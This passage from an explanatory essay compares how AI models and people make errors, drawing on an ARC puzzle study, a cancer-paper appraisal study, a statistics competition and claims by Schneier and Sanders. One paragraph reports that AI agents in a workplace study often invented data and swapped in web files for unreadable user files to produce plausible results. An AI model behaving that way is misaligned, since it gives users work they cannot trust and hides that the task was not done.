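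The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. Each team presumably entered a script it had already checked, while all 20 of the model's attempts counted. The experts' results also vary between teams, whereas the model's vary between runs. Someone who used the model once would have had a 40% chance of getting a script that failed to run or was wildly wrong. None of the nine original expert entries had extreme errors in its estimates, but with so few entries, the true share of entries with such errors could still be as high as 28%. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

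### Why the same average can carry different risk

Most benchmarks report only how often answers are right, or their average score. In an invented example, a surveyor and a model each estimate repair costs for 100 buildings. The surveyor is wrong by £10,000 every time. The model is wrong by £1,000 on 99 buildings and by £901,000 on the other, so its average error is also £10,000.

| | Surveyor | Model |
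|---|---|---|
| Average error | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Typical (median) error | £10,000 | £1,000 |
| Largest error | £10,000 | £901,000 |
| RMSE | £10,000 | about £90,100 |

A large insurer that can absorb any single loss might not care whether it uses the AI system or the surveyor. A small builder that would go bankrupt after losing £200,000 should choose the surveyor. Squaring the errors shows the difference, because one very large error then outweighs many small ones.

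A small trial could mislead the builder, as it could a manager who checks only a few edited documents. A random sample of 20 estimates would miss the bad one 80% of the time, and the model would then look ten times as accurate as the surveyor. Evaluators should therefore report the largest errors and the number of attempts as well as the average.

### Wrong answers to abstract puzzles

The size of an error doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct that reasoning from the wrong answers people and models gave to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid.

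In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. Many people coloured the rightmost shape red instead, which fits the first two examples but not the third. To model such an error, the researchers started with a program that solves the puzzle correctly. An AI model proposed changes to a few lines, and another program ran each altered version. The researchers kept a version only if it gave the same wrong answer as the person or model being tested.

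The answers come from more than 1,700 online participants and two openly available models, one of them run at three levels of reasoning effort. The table shows three of the four model set-ups. The first two rows cover the 400 puzzles that the models attempted. In the last row, the figure for people also covers all 400, but the models' figures cover only the 56 puzzles on which people and every set-up made at least one error. The figures for people and models in that row are therefore only roughly comparable.

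| | People | GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 25% | 72% | 81% |
| Wrong answers that an altered program reproduced | 53% | 63% | 54% | 51% |
| Share of these based on the wrong feature | 45% | 43% | 62% | 64% |

People and models made broadly similar errors. Both most often based their rule on the wrong feature, as in the example with the rightmost shape. Both also tended to use rules that were simpler than the correct one or that explained only some of the examples. Less accurate models simplified more.

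LeGris and colleagues then tested whether classifiers could tell human errors from machine errors on the same puzzle. The only input was which operations the altered program had added or removed. Depending on their type, the classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so given one human and one machine error, they would pick out the machine's about two times in three. For the set-ups that were more accurate than people, the scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing.

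Models added unnecessary arithmetic in 10% to 16% of their modelled errors, compared with about 5% for people. People more often left out a single step of drawing or colouring. People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles, so a similar kind of error doesn't mean they got the same puzzle wrong.

About half the errors matched no altered program, and these could be the most distinctive ones. The method also couldn't easily represent a rule more complicated than the correct one. The participants were not professionals doing their own jobs, and the puzzles require no professional knowledge. The results therefore suggest how people and models might go wrong when looking for a rule, but not how often an accountant and an AI agent would make the same mistake.

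### What models missed in cancer research

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) studies a task closer to professional work. Experts and four models used the same questionnaire to assess 24 papers on whether a virus related to one that causes breast tumours in mice might cause breast cancer in people. Seven specialists took part, three per paper, and a trainee with a background in biostatistics answered the more factual questions.

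Overall, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But the models often failed to comment on a study's sample size or mention the country where it took place, and they were less likely than the experts to point out possible errors or missing information in a paper.

The trainee had found 13 contradictions within the papers. Given the full text, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one of them, and the other two models found none. Given only the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11 and GPT-5 Nano found 9. These three models could therefore recognise most of the contradictions but missed nearly all of them in the full text.

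GPT-5 found five contradictions in the full papers that the trainee had missed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found three, although three of the four models also reported contradictions that did not exist. The 13 contradictions used in the comparison came from the trainee's own list, so the trainee automatically scored 13 out of 13. The comparison therefore shows what the models missed, but not whether a person misses fewer contradictions overall.

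When asked about a study's limitations, the models tended to name the same ones, whereas the experts named different but compatible ones. A second expert would therefore probably add more to the first expert's list than a second model would add to the first model's. The models' lists may have overlapped partly because their answers were longer and so had more points in common. The models also sometimes identified an important limitation that the experts had missed, so an expert and one model together may be more useful than several models.

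### Whether AI errors are more confident and fluent

In their 2025 essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make the common claim that a model sounds as confident when it is completely wrong as when it is right, whereas a person who makes calculus mistakes is also likely to answer some calculus questions with "I don't know".

The 2023 experiment with consultants gives some support to the claim that AI errors are more fluent than human ones, since wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 read better than wrong ones written without it. But the experiment tested people using a model, not a model working alone.

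Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared 48 human workers with four agent set-ups on the same 16 tasks. The agents finished much faster, but their work was worse, and they often invented data to produce a plausible result. When an agent couldn't read a user's file, it might use a different one from the web instead. The workers could use any tools, including AI, so the study compared the agents with people working as they ordinarily would.

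Skilled people also claim more certainty than they should. In the statistics competition, each script had to give, for every estimate, a range that would contain the true effect 95% of the time. Nearly all of the model's ranges contained it less often than that, but so did those of many expert entries. The experts were generally closer to 95% and gave narrower ranges, so they were less overconfident. The competition didn't allow the answer "I don't know", so it can't show whether experts admit ignorance more readily than the model.

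### Whether AI errors are scattered

Schneier and Sanders also write that AI errors occur "without any clustering around particular topics", and that a model may fail on easy and hard questions alike. The evidence with human comparison groups mostly contradicts this. In the ARC puzzles, the models' errors fell largely into a few types, as people's did. The different set-ups also tended to have trouble with the same puzzles. Their success rates correlated at 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, but at only 0.30 to 0.34 with people's. A model's errors can therefore look scattered to someone who judges difficulty by human standards, even when they are concentrated in puzzles that are hard for models.

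People's errors can look just as strange. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short questions about everyday events. In a follow-up with slightly different versions of the questions, a drink or dish stood on a table while somebody turned on the stove. When asked whether it would get warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly answered "colder" for coffee, but less than 1% did for stew, which was also on the table.

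The human participants and many of the models had trouble with similar questions. One small model's results across question types had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. The strongest models were more accurate than people but resembled them less, because they avoided mistakes that people often made. These results are a reason not to treat an odd pattern of errors as unique to AI. They don't show that experts' errors are equally erratic in their own fields, because the study gave quick questions to ordinary participants.

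### Whether only AI repeats its errors

Another common claim is that people learn from their mistakes while AI systems repeat them. An agent that has no record of its earlier runs can't learn from them. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, many of the fixes an agent found by retrying did not last.

People also repeat errors. Studdiford and Lupyan repeated some questions later in the same session for a second group of 70 people. Those who had answered a question wrongly were far more likely to get it wrong again, with a factor of 3.84 in the researchers' analysis. Some also gave reasons for their wrong answers, so inattention doesn't explain all the errors. These results show that people's errors can persist over a short time, but not how well people learn after being corrected.

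The ARC data could help answer that question, because people received feedback after each attempt and could try a puzzle up to three times. LeGris and colleagues used only the first attempts to compare people with models, since the models answered each time without feedback. A fair test would give both the same corrections and then new puzzles that require the same rule. For professional work, the test would also have to run for weeks, because an employee can carry a lesson from one project to the next.

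### Whether AI systems are free of fatigue

Schneier and Sanders note that people make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. A model doesn't get tired, but none of the comparisons in this section measured how tired the people were. LeGris and colleagues removed wrong answers that differed from the correct grid in only one or two cells, because many of these were probably misclicks. This was reasonable for studying how people reason, but it removed the kind of slip that a tired person would be most likely to make.

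AI systems don't get tired, but a larger amount of material or a longer task can still cause them to make more errors. The models in the cancer study found most of the known contradictions in short passages but missed nearly all of them in full papers. In DELEGATE-52, documents deteriorated as the number of edits grew. Splitting up the work might reduce these errors, but taking a break wouldn't.

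*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* cites earlier studies in which people also struggled to find contradictions in full documents, and even in short paragraphs. To separate the effects of text length and fatigue, researchers would have to give people and models the same papers and passages in random order over a full working day, then check whether errors increased with the length of the text, the hours worked or both.
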